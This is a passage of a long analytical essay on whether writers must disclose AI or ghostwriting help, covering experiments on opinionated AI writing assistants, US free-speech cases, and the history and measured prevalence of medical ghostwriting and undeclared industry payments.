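The article on Study 329, the trial of Paxil in adolescents, is a harder case for opponents of a duty to name the tool. Readers knew that the drug company had paid for it, but later researchers could not establish who was responsible for its distortions. A similar problem can arise without a sponsor, because someone who signs an AI-drafted op-ed may believe all of it and still be unable to say where one of its figures came from.

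Anyone who thinks a writer's interests matter more than the writer's tools should also find Gigot's own test incomplete, because it leaves out the writer's investments, even for a column about bond yields.

### Whether the view stays the signer's own

Gigot assumes that a signer who approves an AI-assisted text already held its view, or at least holds it independently of the software. Druckenmiller made a similar claim to Stein when he called the column "my message". Researchers have studied a related question by giving people writing assistants that favour one side of an issue.

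*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this kind on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest used an editor in which GPT-3, an early language model, suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society when helping some participants and that it is bad when helping the others.

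Other people then judged each sentence without knowing how the writer had produced it. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side its suggestions supported. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so accepting suggestions to finish sooner doesn't fully explain the effect. Those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time for five sentences, were still affected, though less than those who hurried.

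Their opinions moved as well. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect size was 0.22 standard deviations, which would put the average person in the favourable group at about the 59th percentile of the control group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (0.19). Few people noticed the slant. Among participants who already agreed with the assistant, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed.

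Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues, several of whom had worked on that experiment, ran two more with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant made suggestions favouring testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so learning new arguments can't account for the whole effect.

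About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This group selected itself, so the result should be read with caution. But people who refuse every suggestion in favour of testing are, if anything, more likely to dislike tests, which would make a shift towards testing harder to find.

The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used a slanted assistant moved towards its side, while the control group did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias in advance and told others just after they had finished, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence on them, according to the published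 abstract on beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

These results don't transfer easily to an investor's op-ed. The researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions, which appeared unasked while people were still deciding what to say. Someone who tells a chatbot to argue against bond buybacks has already chosen a side, so the software has less chance to change it. Nobody followed participants long enough to learn whether the shifts lasted. None of the experiments tested human ghostwriters, who might influence clients just as much, so they can't show that Gigot's comparison is wrong.

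An AI assistant may change a signer's reasons more easily than their conclusion. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with a slanted assistant, replaying each session and pausing where suggestions appeared. Participants often had only half formed a thought when a suggestion arrived, and they switched to deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion. One who already disliked social media said, "I probably would've given a different reason". Another had planned to write mainly about its benefits but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could always delete what they had accepted.

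Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They found that seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted whether a participant wrote about it, even beyond the text people had accepted directly. Because the earlier result came from the same sessions, this analysis explains it more than it confirms it.

Gigot wanted an "original argument" and was satisfied that the column was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion", but his statement did not distinguish between the two conditions. These interviews show that a writer can meet the second without the first. The participant with a new reason for disliking social media expressed a genuine opinion, but the argument was not originally their own. This hardly matters to readers who mainly want to know which side an expert is on, but it matters a good deal to those who rely on the expert to pick out the important considerations.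 The expert may not be able to tell them that the argument came from elsewhere.

### How an unslanted assistant changes a text

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used ordinary chatbots that were not instructed to take sides. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals from a list of 100. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version of each paragraph, and the researchers asked the writer to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, usually very slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in a little over half of those cases they said this was because it expressed their opinion better.

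Some 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without hearing anything about AI. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. How much the readers' impressions changed depended on what the writer had given the chatbot:

| What the writer supplied | Closest kind of AI help | Average change across 20 ratings, in points |
|---|---|---|
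| A number from 0 to 100 showing agreement | AI supplies the argument | 10.5 |
| Two or more reasons as bullet points | Drafting from notes | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph, to "improve" | Polishing | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph, to "rewrite" | Polishing | 4.8 |

The total barely changed when writers supplied their own reasons. Those who supplied a full draft came across more as they did in their own writing, but even polishing changed how readers saw them.

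The writers had said they would not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme, yet they approved texts that did. Warning them did not change how often they edited or which version they chose. The researchers then built a system that generated several drafts and picked the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's position. It cut the exaggeration by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. AI companies therefore have little commercial reason to fix the problem.

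This weakens the idea that a signer's approval guarantees the strength of a claim, but it doesn't show that the AI paragraphs misrepresented what people believed. Röttger and colleagues compared each one with the writer's own paragraph, and people who write clumsily can understate a firm conviction. Some of the writers who said the AI had expressed their opinion better may have been right. The writers also had little at stake. Someone about to publish under their own name in a national newspaper would probably read the draft more carefully.

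In two further experiments, readers who didn't know about the AI help trusted and agreed with the AI texts more. Given 20 pence to share with a paragraph's author in a game where trust could earn them money, they handed over 1.56 pence more on average when AI had written the paragraph. AI paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. But when the AI version barely changed readers' impressions of the writer, it was not significantly more persuasive. That fits a rule requiring writers to disclose heavier AI help but not light polishing.

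Gigot's supporters should reconsider if ordinary AI assistants change the conclusions of experienced contributors. To test this, researchers could record contributors' views before they draft anything, assign each of them a chatbot, a human ghostwriter or no help, and question them again a month later. If the chatbot changed their views no more than the ghostwriter did, people who accept speechwriters would have little reason to single out AI. Supporters of disclosure should soften their position if people who sign AI-drafted articles can explain and defend them under questioning as well as articles they wrote themselves.

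### Unsigned argument and compelled speech

The view that some writers owe no disclosure at all has a long history, especially in the United States. Hamilton, Madison and Jay wrote as "Publius" in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, and their opponents replied as "Brutus" and "Cato". A pseudonym protected writers from reprisals and made it harder for readers to dismiss an argument because of who had made it.

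The leading modern case on anonymous political writing is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, which she had composed on her home computer, at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some copies carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio banned unsigned campaign literature, and its Elections Commission fined her $100. The US Supreme Court decided by 7 votes to 2 that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

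Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, treated leaving out a name like any other choice about what a text contains. Ohio argued that voters needed the information, but Stevens answered that the name of a private citizen whom readers don't know adds little to their ability to judge a leaflet. The same could be said of the name of any software she used to write it. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, partly because people who don't have to sign what they write can more easily escape responsibility for it.

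American courts are also wary of laws that make people add facts to their speech. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had gone to charity. The figure was true, but having to announce it could end the conversation before a fundraiser had explained the cause. The Court indicated the state could still require fundraisers to reveal they were professionals. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court upheld rules requiring the sponsors of election advertisements to identify themselves.

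These decisions treat financial interests roughly as Gigot's supporters would. Governments have more room to require people to reveal who is paying than to require a private citizen to explain how she wrote a leaflet. A law requiring individuals to label AI help in political writing would probably face a demanding test in court. But the First Amendment restrains only governments, so a newspaper's opinion page may ask contributors anything about their use of chatbots and reject those who won't answer.

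Supporters of tool disclosure can reply that a pseudonym hides the author's name without misleading readers about who wrote the text. New Yorkers who read Publius knew that they didn't know the author, but Petrie invites readers to rely on her training as a nurse when she signs her letter. If she wants Publius's freedom, she can leave off her name, and her readers will know to judge the letter on its contents alone.

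That answers most of the appeal to tradition, but not all of it. Newspapers seldom print anonymous letters, and officials may ignore them, so a writer who doesn't sign can lose the audience. Petrie could also object that her name is genuine. The inference that she worked out the argument may be false, but she never said that she had.

The unsigned texts were not entirely harmless, either. Hamilton and Madison had both attended the convention that drafted the Constitution and had signed it, and readers of Publius might have wanted to know that. McIntyre acted alone except for some help from her son and a friend, but the signature "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers" suggested a group. A leaflet with that signature could mislead a few voters about how many people opposed the levy. A campaign that sends officials AI-drafted letters over hundreds of real signatures can mislead them far more about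 the extent of its support, and it can't claim McIntyre's reasons for privacy, because it wants officials to see the names.

### Writers who need help with the language

The other argument for exempting some writers concerns people who could not write for the public without AI. A care worker who speaks Polish at home might want to object to a cut in her town's night buses. She knows which shifts end after the last bus and who walks home. She writes her points in Polish, and a chatbot turns them into a fluent English letter. A man with dyslexia might dictate his objections, and someone whose hands tire quickly might type only a few words of each sentence. All three know their subject and believe what they sign, but they need help with the prose.

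Readers draw conclusions about writers from their prose. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance multiplied the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker by 4.1. If half of a paragraph's readers would have thought so without the help, about 80% would with it. Readers also guessed that writers who had help were better educated and had higher incomes. Writers who seemed unusually hesitant in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6.

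A compulsory label could reduce that benefit. The care worker's readers might suspect that the software had invented her argument about the buses, when it had only translated it. A label that explained why she needed help would be fairer to her, but it would make her reveal something about herself, which native speakers who write well would not have to do. For a signer with a disability, that could be medical information.

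AI help also has drawbacks. The repository page for *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an early report of the experiments by Williams-Ceci's team, also summarises a study of 118 people in India and the United States. AI suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians and pulled the Indians towards Western ways of writing. The care worker's letter may end up sounding like everyone else's, without the phrasing that would have shown a councillor who was speaking.

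Her case supports exempting language help from disclosure much better than it supports leaving all AI help undisclosed. If asked whether any claim, source or reason in her letter first came from an AI system, she could truthfully answer no, while a fluent native speaker who had asked AI for three arguments against the bus company would have to answer yes. *The New York Times* forbids outside writers from using AI even to rephrase, so it would reject her letter, but it would presumably accept one that her employer's press officer had polished by hand.

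No one knows how many people would stay silent if they had to declare AI help. An opinion page could find out by asking a random half of its contributors about AI help on the submission form and comparing how many in each group submit their pieces, with a separate count for people writing in a second language. If many of them gave up, supporters of disclosure would have good reason to exempt language help entirely. If hardly anyone did, the case for asking nothing would rest mainly on writers who fear reprisals, and they have more to lose from having their names printed than from a note about software.

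## Disclosure reforms in medicine and what they achieved

Paul Gigot doubted that newspapers could make a disclosure rule work, and medical journals have decades of experience with the same problem. Since 1985, journal editors, professional writers, drug companies, universities and the US government have introduced rules meant to show readers who wrote a medical article or who paid its authors. Most of these rules depend on the honesty of the people they apply to. Estimates of the share of articles with a ghost author range from under 1% to 91%, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

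### Rules for authors and their writers

The ICMJE, the medical editors' committee, first issued guidance on authorship in 1985. For years it set three of today's four conditions for authorship: a substantial contribution to the design or data, drafting or critical revision, and final approval. Authors took responsibility only for "appropriate portions of the content". In 2013 the committee added the fourth condition, accountability for the whole work. Nearly 2,000 journals had adopted the committee's recommendations, according to *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing* (Matheson, 2016).

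The conditions mainly exclude guest authors. A department head who only secured the funding or a professor who only read the draft fails at least one of them.

Contributor statements address another weakness, that a byline lists names but not what each person did. In 1997 Drummond Rennie and two colleagues proposed making contributors accountable for their own parts of the work. If an article lists each person's tasks, a guest author has to claim specific work, which is a more definite lie than appearing in a byline. Readers can also notice if nobody is listed as having analysed the data.

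Professional medical writers had their own reason to act, since each scandal damaged their trade. The American Medical Writers Association adopted a position statement in 2002, and its European counterpart published guidelines in 2005. According to *Ghostwriting prevalence among AMWA and EMWA members* (Hamilton and Jacobs, 2016), writers, editors and the drug industry came to agree that a professional may help write an article as long as it discloses the help and any conflicts of interest. From 2010 the American association also required an ethics workshop for each of its certificates. These rules put some of the responsibility for disclosure on the writer, who always knows about the ghostwriting.

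Good Publication Practice, a code for drug companies and their contractors, first appeared in 2003. Under the code, companies were supposed to apply the same authorship criteria to employees and outside academics, make clear their part in the analysis and writing, and involve statisticians in preparing publications. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) reported that only six drug companies had endorsed it.

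Revised versions followed in 2009, 2015 and 2022. The 2022 version, as quoted in Bernisson's *A portrait of commissioned literature* (2026), describes a medical writer as someone who "supports the work of individual publications". Articles should acknowledge such a writer as a contributor, which normally keeps the writer's name off the byline.

### University bans, settlements and Open Payments

Universities, unlike journals, can discipline a professor who signs a ghostwritten paper. But in *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States*, Lacasse and Leo (2010) examined the policies of 50 centres and found that only 10 explicitly prohibited ghostwriting.

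American authorities put pressure on the companies. A drug company that settles fraud allegations often signs a corporate integrity agreement, accepting several years of monitoring to keep selling to public health programmes. Some of these agreements include rules on how the company plans its publications. Bernisson and Sismondo (2025), in *How big is the medical writing industry?*, think that the agreements and medical writers' own debates about transparency led more articles to acknowledge medical writing, but probably didn't increase the amount of it. They found 20,498 papers in the Web of Science database that mention such help, 99.9% of them published since 2008. Web of Science only began recording acknowledgements that year, so the scarcity of earlier papers is limited evidence of reform.

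Under a law passed in 2010, makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they pay American doctors, and since 2014 the government has published the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. Because the reports don't depend on authors, anyone can use them to check a doctor's declaration of interests. However, the database doesn't cover help with drafting. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that Wyeth paid academics for signing its articles, so Open Payments might not have revealed those arrangements even if it had existed at the time.

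### How often articles have ghost authors

The most alarming figure comes from Gøtzsche's team, which compared published articles with trial protocols instead of relying on authors to report ghostwriting. The protocols, or detailed plans, were for drug trials that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. The team counted someone as a ghost author if they wrote the protocol, analysed the data or wrote the manuscript but were not named in the article, even in the acknowledgements. Of 44 company-initiated trials, 33 had a ghost author (75%, with a margin of error from 60% to 87%). When the team also counted people who were thanked in the article but deserved a byline, the number rose to 40 (91%).

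In 31 trials the ghosts were statisticians, so the findings don't show that ghostwriters wrote three quarters of these articles. The researchers had almost no way of finding hidden writers, because none of the protocols mentioned them. Company employees were named as authors on 28 of the 44 articles, so readers of most of them could see that the company had taken part. They still couldn't tell who had done the data analysis, which largely determines what a trial report can contain. In 26 protocols the company had reserved the analysis or the writing for itself, and no protocol gave the outside doctors a role in the analysis.

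The trials also began before most of the reforms, so they are better as a baseline than as a test of the reforms' effects. Gøtzsche and colleagues doubted that much had changed by 2007, because protocols from 2004 were about as restrictive of doctors' right to publish as the older ones.

Two surveys came closer to a before-and-after comparison. Editors at *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, led a survey of corresponding authors whose articles appeared in six leading journals in 2008, and compared the answers with a similar survey for 1996. According to Phil Davis's summary on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, the share of articles with a ghost author fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Guest authorship changed little overall, from 19.3% to 17.6%, and rose among research articles. The share of articles with either problem fell from 29.1% to 21%, according to *Inappropriate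 authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (2012), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors.

In the most direct test of contributor statements so far, journals that required them did no better than journals that didn't. The test covered only six journals, which may also differ in other ways.

The surveys did not cover the same six journals. *PLoS Medicine*, one of the six in 2008, did not exist in 1996, and Bernisson notes that three of the journals in the first survey were smaller ones, so part of the modest decline could reflect the choice of journals. About 70% of the authors responded in 2008, and those with something to hide had reason to ignore the questionnaire or answer it untruthfully.

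Four times between 2005 and 2014, Hamilton and Jacobs asked all members of the American and European writers' associations what share of the manuscripts they had substantially worked on in the past year did not disclose their help.

| Year | Members who took part | Manuscripts with undisclosed help | Writers who usually or always asked for acknowledgement | Of those, usually or always got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
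| 2005 | 28% | 61.8% | 50% | 83% |
| 2008 | 14% | 41.7% | 69% | 88% |
| 2011 | 12% | 33.0% | 80% | 94% |
| 2014 | 8% | 34.4% | 79% | 95% |

Writers began to ask for acknowledgement much more often, and most who asked got it. By 2014 about 21% of the writers rarely or never asked, while only about 4% asked and were usually refused. If these answers are accurate, the writers' associations could do more by persuading members who rarely or never ask to start asking than by confronting companies.

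Falling participation could in theory explain the whole improvement, if practice never changed and the worst offenders stopped responding. The main figure comes from 744 writers in 2005 and 354 in 2014. If they all wrote equally many manuscripts, the 390 who disappeared would have had to leave about 87% of theirs undisclosed to explain the decline. This is possible but extreme, so some of the decline is probably real. However, the share of respondents who knew the ICMJE rules rose from 54% to 85%, and people who know a rule may be less willing to admit breaking it. Hamilton and Jacobs, former presidents of the two associations, acknowledge this problem and call the 2014 rate "unacceptably high".

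### Why the estimates differ so much

The figures use different definitions of a ghost and divide by different totals.

| Figure | Share of what | Who counts as a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 44 company-initiated trials, approved 1994–95 | An unnamed statistician, protocol author or writer |
| 7.9% | Articles in six leading journals, 2008 | Any important contributor left unnamed, as reported by an author |
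| 0.16% | Articles in the same 2008 survey | An unnamed writer |
| 34.4% | Manuscripts that professional writers worked on, 2014 | The writer who answered the survey |

The second and third rows come from the same survey of authors. Hamilton and Jacobs report that only 0.16% of the articles had an unnamed writer, down from 1.4% in 1996. Most of the ghost authors in these journals were therefore probably researchers or statisticians who weren't credited. Leaving them out may be unfair and may obscure who is responsible for the work, but it doesn't necessarily hide a drug company's involvement.

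Estimates of guest authorship depend just as much on the definition. In a survey reported in *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, 41.9% of authors reported a co-author who had done only tasks that don't justify authorship under the guidelines. Only 14.7% said yes when asked whether any co-author was an honorary one.

*Systematic review on the primary and secondary reporting* (Stretton, 2014) examined the original estimates of ghostwriting and how later articles cited them. According to *Ghostwriters in the scientific world*, six of the surveys she reviewed put possible ghostwriting between 0.9% and 24.1%. Stretton concluded that the evidence was limited and often "outdated, misleading or mistaken", and that researchers should stop inflating it with unusual definitions or mixing ghostwriting with other authorship problems.

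Figures on ghostwriting have often been misread. In his blog post, Davis took the writers' survey to mean that 42% of articles were ghostwritten in 2008, but a reader pointed out that this would be true only if professional writers worked on every article. pharmaphorum's *Ghostwriting* traces a popular claim that half the medical literature is ghostwritten to David Healy, who was talking about articles on drugs and apparently based the number on his study of one drug, Zoloft. Critics of the industry still make such mistakes. Bernisson and Sismondo wrote in 2025 that as much as 11% of English-language biomedical publications might be ghostwritten, but their source is the survey of six journals in 1996, which counted every kind of unnamed contributor.

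Hamilton and Jacobs tried to estimate how much of the literature as a whole is ghostwritten. An earlier study had found that 6% of articles in high-ranking journals declared help from a medical writer. If writers leave a third of their work undisclosed, there is one undisclosed article for every two disclosed ones, so another 3% of articles would be ghostwritten. Hamilton and Jacobs advise caution because the two figures come from different sources. The figures also come from different years, the 6% from 2006 and the one-third from 2014. Using the 2005 rate of 61.8% undisclosed gives 6% × 61.8 ÷ 38.2, or nearly 10%.

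More recent studies mostly count the writers whom articles name. The limbic, an Australian medical news site, reported on a study of 600 large cancer trials conducted between 2003 and 2018. Of the published papers, 43.3% disclosed a professional writer; the share was 54% among those with industry funding and 3% among the rest. *Frequency and Characteristics of Trials Using Medical Writer Support* (Buck, Haslam and colleagues, 2023) reports that 141 of 270 cancer trial papers (52.2%) published in six leading journals in 2021 and 2022 acknowledged a professional writer. Acknowledged writers are now common in this field, but these studies don't measure how many others remain hidden.

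Bernisson came closest to an up-to-date measure of hidden writing. She collected 4,784 papers that writing and research firms had listed on their websites or that appeared in company documents released through lawsuits. Only 18% acknowledged such a firm and 33.6% had one in the byline, so at least 48% named no firm in either place. The share that was ghostwritten may be much lower, because one research institute produced more than half of the full collection and may have listed studies on which it did the research but not the writing. The database also lacks acknowledgements for many older papers.

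### Declared interests and the companies' own records

Open Payments made it possible to check authors' declarations without a lawsuit. In one study of two leading journals, 86 of the 106 authors who had received industry payments had not disclosed all of them. Researchers have made similar checks in narrower fields. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers 247 American doctors who wrote about an implant used in pelvic surgery. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* is about drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* and *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* cover surgeons' conference talks.

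| Authors checked | Had payments to declare | Left some or all undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading journals | 106 | 86 (81%) |
| Pelvic mesh studies | 149 | 121 (81%) |
| Surgical meeting | 73 | At least 37 (51%) |
| SAGES surgical meetings, 2023 and 2024 | 165 | At least 82 (50%) |
| Bowel disease drug studies | 116 | 27 (23%) |

According to a study of the SAGES meetings, 88% of authors disclosed properly, but that figure includes the many surgeons with nothing significant to disclose. Among the surgeons who did have something to disclose, whose talks an audience might want to discount, about half declared nothing.

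An undeclared payment isn't always a serious omission. Of the 121 pelvic mesh authors who failed to declare payments, 54 had received between $100 and $1,000 over three years, which might have paid for a few meals. The bowel disease researchers counted only payments they considered relevant, which may be why they found a much lower rate. But at the first surgical meeting, the people who declared nothing despite a significant conflict had received $93,056 on average, not significantly less than the $116,447 paid to those who did declare.

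The lesson for opinion pages is that asking contributors about their interests will leave many of those interests undisclosed, even when the contributors belong to a profession with detailed rules and know that a public record exists. No public database like Open Payments covers a gas company's fee to a retired nurse who writes to her local paper.

### Alastair Matheson's criticism

Matheson, who worked for drug companies and their marketing agencies for most of the period from 1994 to 2012, argues that the authorship rules have become a tool for the practice they were supposed to prevent. In *How Industry Uses the ICMJE Guidelines to Manipulate Authorship* (2011), he calls the three conditions then in force a "triple lock" because failing any one of them keeps a person off the byline.

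Suppose a company designs a trial, runs it, analyses the results and hires a writer to draft the article. A professor comments on the design, revises a few paragraphs and approves the final version. The professor meets all three conditions for authorship. The company's statistician doesn't, having shaped the findings but never approved the final text, and neither does the writer, who had no part in the design or the data. The rules therefore allow the professor's name to lead the byline while the acknowledgements thank the writer for "editorial assistance", and most readers will think the professor wrote the article.

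Matheson's main point is that attribution must inform readers, not just document what happened. Small print puts the information on record, but busy doctors remember the names at the top. He would put companies and their writers in the byline, with the name of the drug directly underneath, and have a company lawyer sign a statement of who planned and wrote the piece. The journal *Neurology* had already gone part of the way by requiring anyone who wrote the first draft or answered the reviewers to be listed as an author.

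This stems from an older disagreement about whether writing is part of the thinking. In a 1995 exchange in *JAMA* that Matheson quotes, DeBakey and DeBakey argued that composing a medical report means analysing and interpreting the data, so ghostwriters had no place in the profession. The editors Annette Flanagin and Drummond Rennie replied that many scientists need help with writing and that journals should disclose this help rather than forbid it. The ICMJE took the editors' side. People who regard a chatbot's draft as mere help with the prose make a similar judgement.

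In 2016 Matheson went further in the *BMJ*, accusing companies of making ghostwriting seem legitimate by changing what the word meant (summarised in EASE's *Ghostwriting in drug marketing*, 2016). If ghostwriting means undisclosed writing, any acknowledgement of the writer, however vague, means an article isn't ghostwritten. Matheson later pointed out that by this definition even the article on Study 329 wasn't ghostwritten, since its writer had been thanked for "editorial assistance".

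### The publication professionals' reply

The International Society for Medical Publication Professionals, which had more than 1,500 members, rejected the accusation. Its president, Weigel, answered in *Medical literature has seen a positive evolution of transparency* (2016) that there had been no rebranding, only more complete disclosure. The Publication Plan's *Defining ghostwriting* (2016) sets out more specific objections from a second group, the Global Alliance of Publications Professionals. The group said writers who work openly are not ghostwriters, and that the ICMJE rules let a writer who meets all four conditions become an author. Journals, not companies, decide where acknowledgements appear and how small the print is. The group also cited evidence that companies generally don't control what writers say.

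The alliance is right about the wording of the rules. The ICMJE also revised its text in 2013 to say that nobody should use the criteria to exclude people from authorship by denying them the chance to revise or approve an article. This helps a company statistician who contributed to the analysis, but it does little for a writer who joins after the results are in, because that writer fails the first condition. A hired writer who helps choose the argument and the studies for a review article, a format that was very useful to Wyeth, arguably does meet the first condition. Whether that writer is named as an author then depends largely on whether the company and the academics want a hired writer in the byline.

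If hired writers tilt articles towards their clients even when the articles name them, those articles should reach favourable conclusions more often. Buck and colleagues found that 80% of cancer papers with a hired writer did so, compared with 69% of those without. They report no association after adjusting for funding and other differences between the trials. However, the estimated odds ratio barely changed, from 1.81 to 1.84, while the margin of error widened to include no effect, so the question is still open.

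In the same data, papers with writers were also more likely to describe trials that had met their main goal, 59% against 50%. Favourable conclusions outnumbered successful trials by 21 percentage points in these papers and by 19 points in the others. If there was spin, researchers writing alone seem to have produced almost as much of it. But this comparison can't rule out influence at an earlier stage, such as the choice of what to measure.

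Some people closer to the industry's position than Matheson also think acknowledging the writer is not enough. Langdon-Neuner, who edited the European medical writers' own journal, argued in *Medical Ghost-Writing* (2008) that the wording of acknowledgements and access to the raw data also needed attention. Jay Siwek, the editor of *American Family Physician*, wrote in *Disclosing industry ties in articles is not enough* (2016) that ghostwriting had stopped being the problem once companies realised they only had to disclose the writer. He wanted journals to refuse reviews and editorials from anyone with industry ties.

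Medical journals now often print a sentence naming the person who provided medical writing support, their employer, and the company that paid for it. If one of Wyeth's reviews had carried such a sentence, doctors would have learned that a DesignWrite employee provided writing support and that Wyeth paid for it, which is a real improvement on what they were told. They still wouldn't have known that Wyeth had settled the article's message before anyone approached the academic.

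Matheson asked the trade associations to reveal this kind of planning, including key messages, fees and lists of the articles their members had produced. In a letter to the *BMJ*, *Trade associations' joint statement on transparency*, he reports that they agreed to none of it. Much of the information would have belonged to their clients, so the associations may not have been free to release it. Matheson had a competing interest, as he had been a paid expert witness against a drug company the year before.

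### Who exposed ghostwriting and what happened to the signers

Lawsuits, rather than the authorship rules, exposed the best-known cases, Wyeth's hormone articles and Monsanto's glyphosate review. But *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* lists five more drugs, including the antipsychotics olanzapine and quetiapine, for which courts still kept the evidence sealed.

Academics who signed ghostwritten articles faced little risk of punishment, even when they were exposed. Stern and Lemmens (2011), in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, found no public sign that universities had punished any of the established academics linked to ghostwritten articles. Medical licensing bodies had imposed no serious penalties in the few cases they examined. The World Association of Medical Editors tells journals to publish a notice naming the company and the submitting author, and to inform the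 author's university. *PLoS Medicine* called for retractions and bans on future submissions. But some editors said policing authorship wasn't their job.

Stern and Lemmens suggest several reasons why universities might not punish academics who sign company articles as guest authors. These academics are often successful and bring in grants. It can be hard to establish how much they contributed to an article. A university that punished them might also have to look at laboratory heads who put their names on all their juniors' papers.

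Publishers have a financial reason to avoid the subject, since companies buy reprints and advertising from them. Some also own writing firms. Bernisson found that inScience Communications, the firm acknowledged most often in articles, belongs to Springer Nature, and that at least 119 of its papers appeared in that group's journals. She also checked 229 papers that companies such as Purdue, Mallinckrodt and Philip Morris had listed as produced for them. No journal had retracted any of these papers or attached an expression of concern. Some may deserve neither, since commissioning a paper isn't misconduct in itself, but these companies have a record of promoting misleading claims in scientific journals.

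Disclosure has not made commissioned articles unattractive to companies either. Bernisson cites prices of $13,375 to $18,000 for a manuscript in the late 1990s and a quote of $37,924 in 2015. Inflation accounts for part of the increase, but companies would be unlikely to pay more if doctors had learned to ignore the articles.

### The proposal to treat guest authorship as fraud

Since journals and universities had done so little, Stern and Lemmens proposed using the courts. Many journals make authors sign a form confirming that they meet the ICMJE conditions. A guest author who signs it makes a false statement to obtain a publication that helps with promotions, grants and work as an expert witness. The journal and its readers lose an honest article that would have been published instead. Stern and Lemmens argued that this meets the legal definition of fraud.

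One proposal would let readers sue together under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), an American law against repeated offences such as fraud by mail or email. A guest author who signed two articles on the same drug within ten years might be liable. If a subscription costs $100 and the journal prints 100 articles a year, each subscriber loses $1 on a fraudulent article. RICO triples damages, so 20,000 subscribers could claim $60,000. That is little money for a drug company, which is one reason to aim the lawsuits at academics, who would also fear for their reputations.

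Against the companies, Stern and Lemmens suggest a different claim, "fraud on the court", which applies when lawyers deceive the court. Their precedent began in 1926, when employees of Hartford-Empire wrote an article praising the company's method of moulding glass, and William Clarke, the president of a glass workers' union, agreed to sign it. Hartford used the article to obtain a patent and later to win a lawsuit against a competitor, Hazel-Atlas. Years later, another case forced Hartford to open its files, and the article's origin came out. In 1944 the US Supreme Court threw out the earlier judgment. Hartford insisted that the article's claims were accurate, but the Court answered that "truth needs no disguise" and that the article should have appeared as a brief for the company.

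This part of the proposal is more promising because it would make ghostwritten articles risky to cite in the lawsuits where companies most need them. It also avoids arguments over whether each article was scientifically correct. The claim against guest authors has less support from past cases. In *Strom v. Scios*, a court allowed the government to argue that a company's ghostwritten articles had contributed to false claims for public money. The court had not yet decided whether the allegations were true, and the case seems to have depended on what the articles said about the drug rather than who signed them.

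Proving that a signer lied would be difficult too. The form requires a "substantial" contribution, which nobody has defined precisely. Sandra Leiblum, who had insisted on many changes to DesignWrite's draft, could have plausibly argued that she qualified. The threat would work best against academics who signed after a glance, but companies can easily avoid that situation by inviting each professor to a planning meeting, asking for comments on the draft and keeping the emails. The form would then be true, even though the company had still chosen the subject, the data and the message.

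## Whether authors declare AI help when journals require it

Since 2023, most leading academic journals have told authors to declare when an AI system helped write a paper. The surveys of medical writers relied on what people said about themselves, but researchers studying AI help can compare what authors declare with signs of AI in their wording. In most journals studied so far, authors declare AI help in fewer than one paper in ten, and the wording suggests that many more use it. Low rates aren't inevitable, as two computer science conferences got far more declarations.

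### Seventy-six declarations in 75,172 papers

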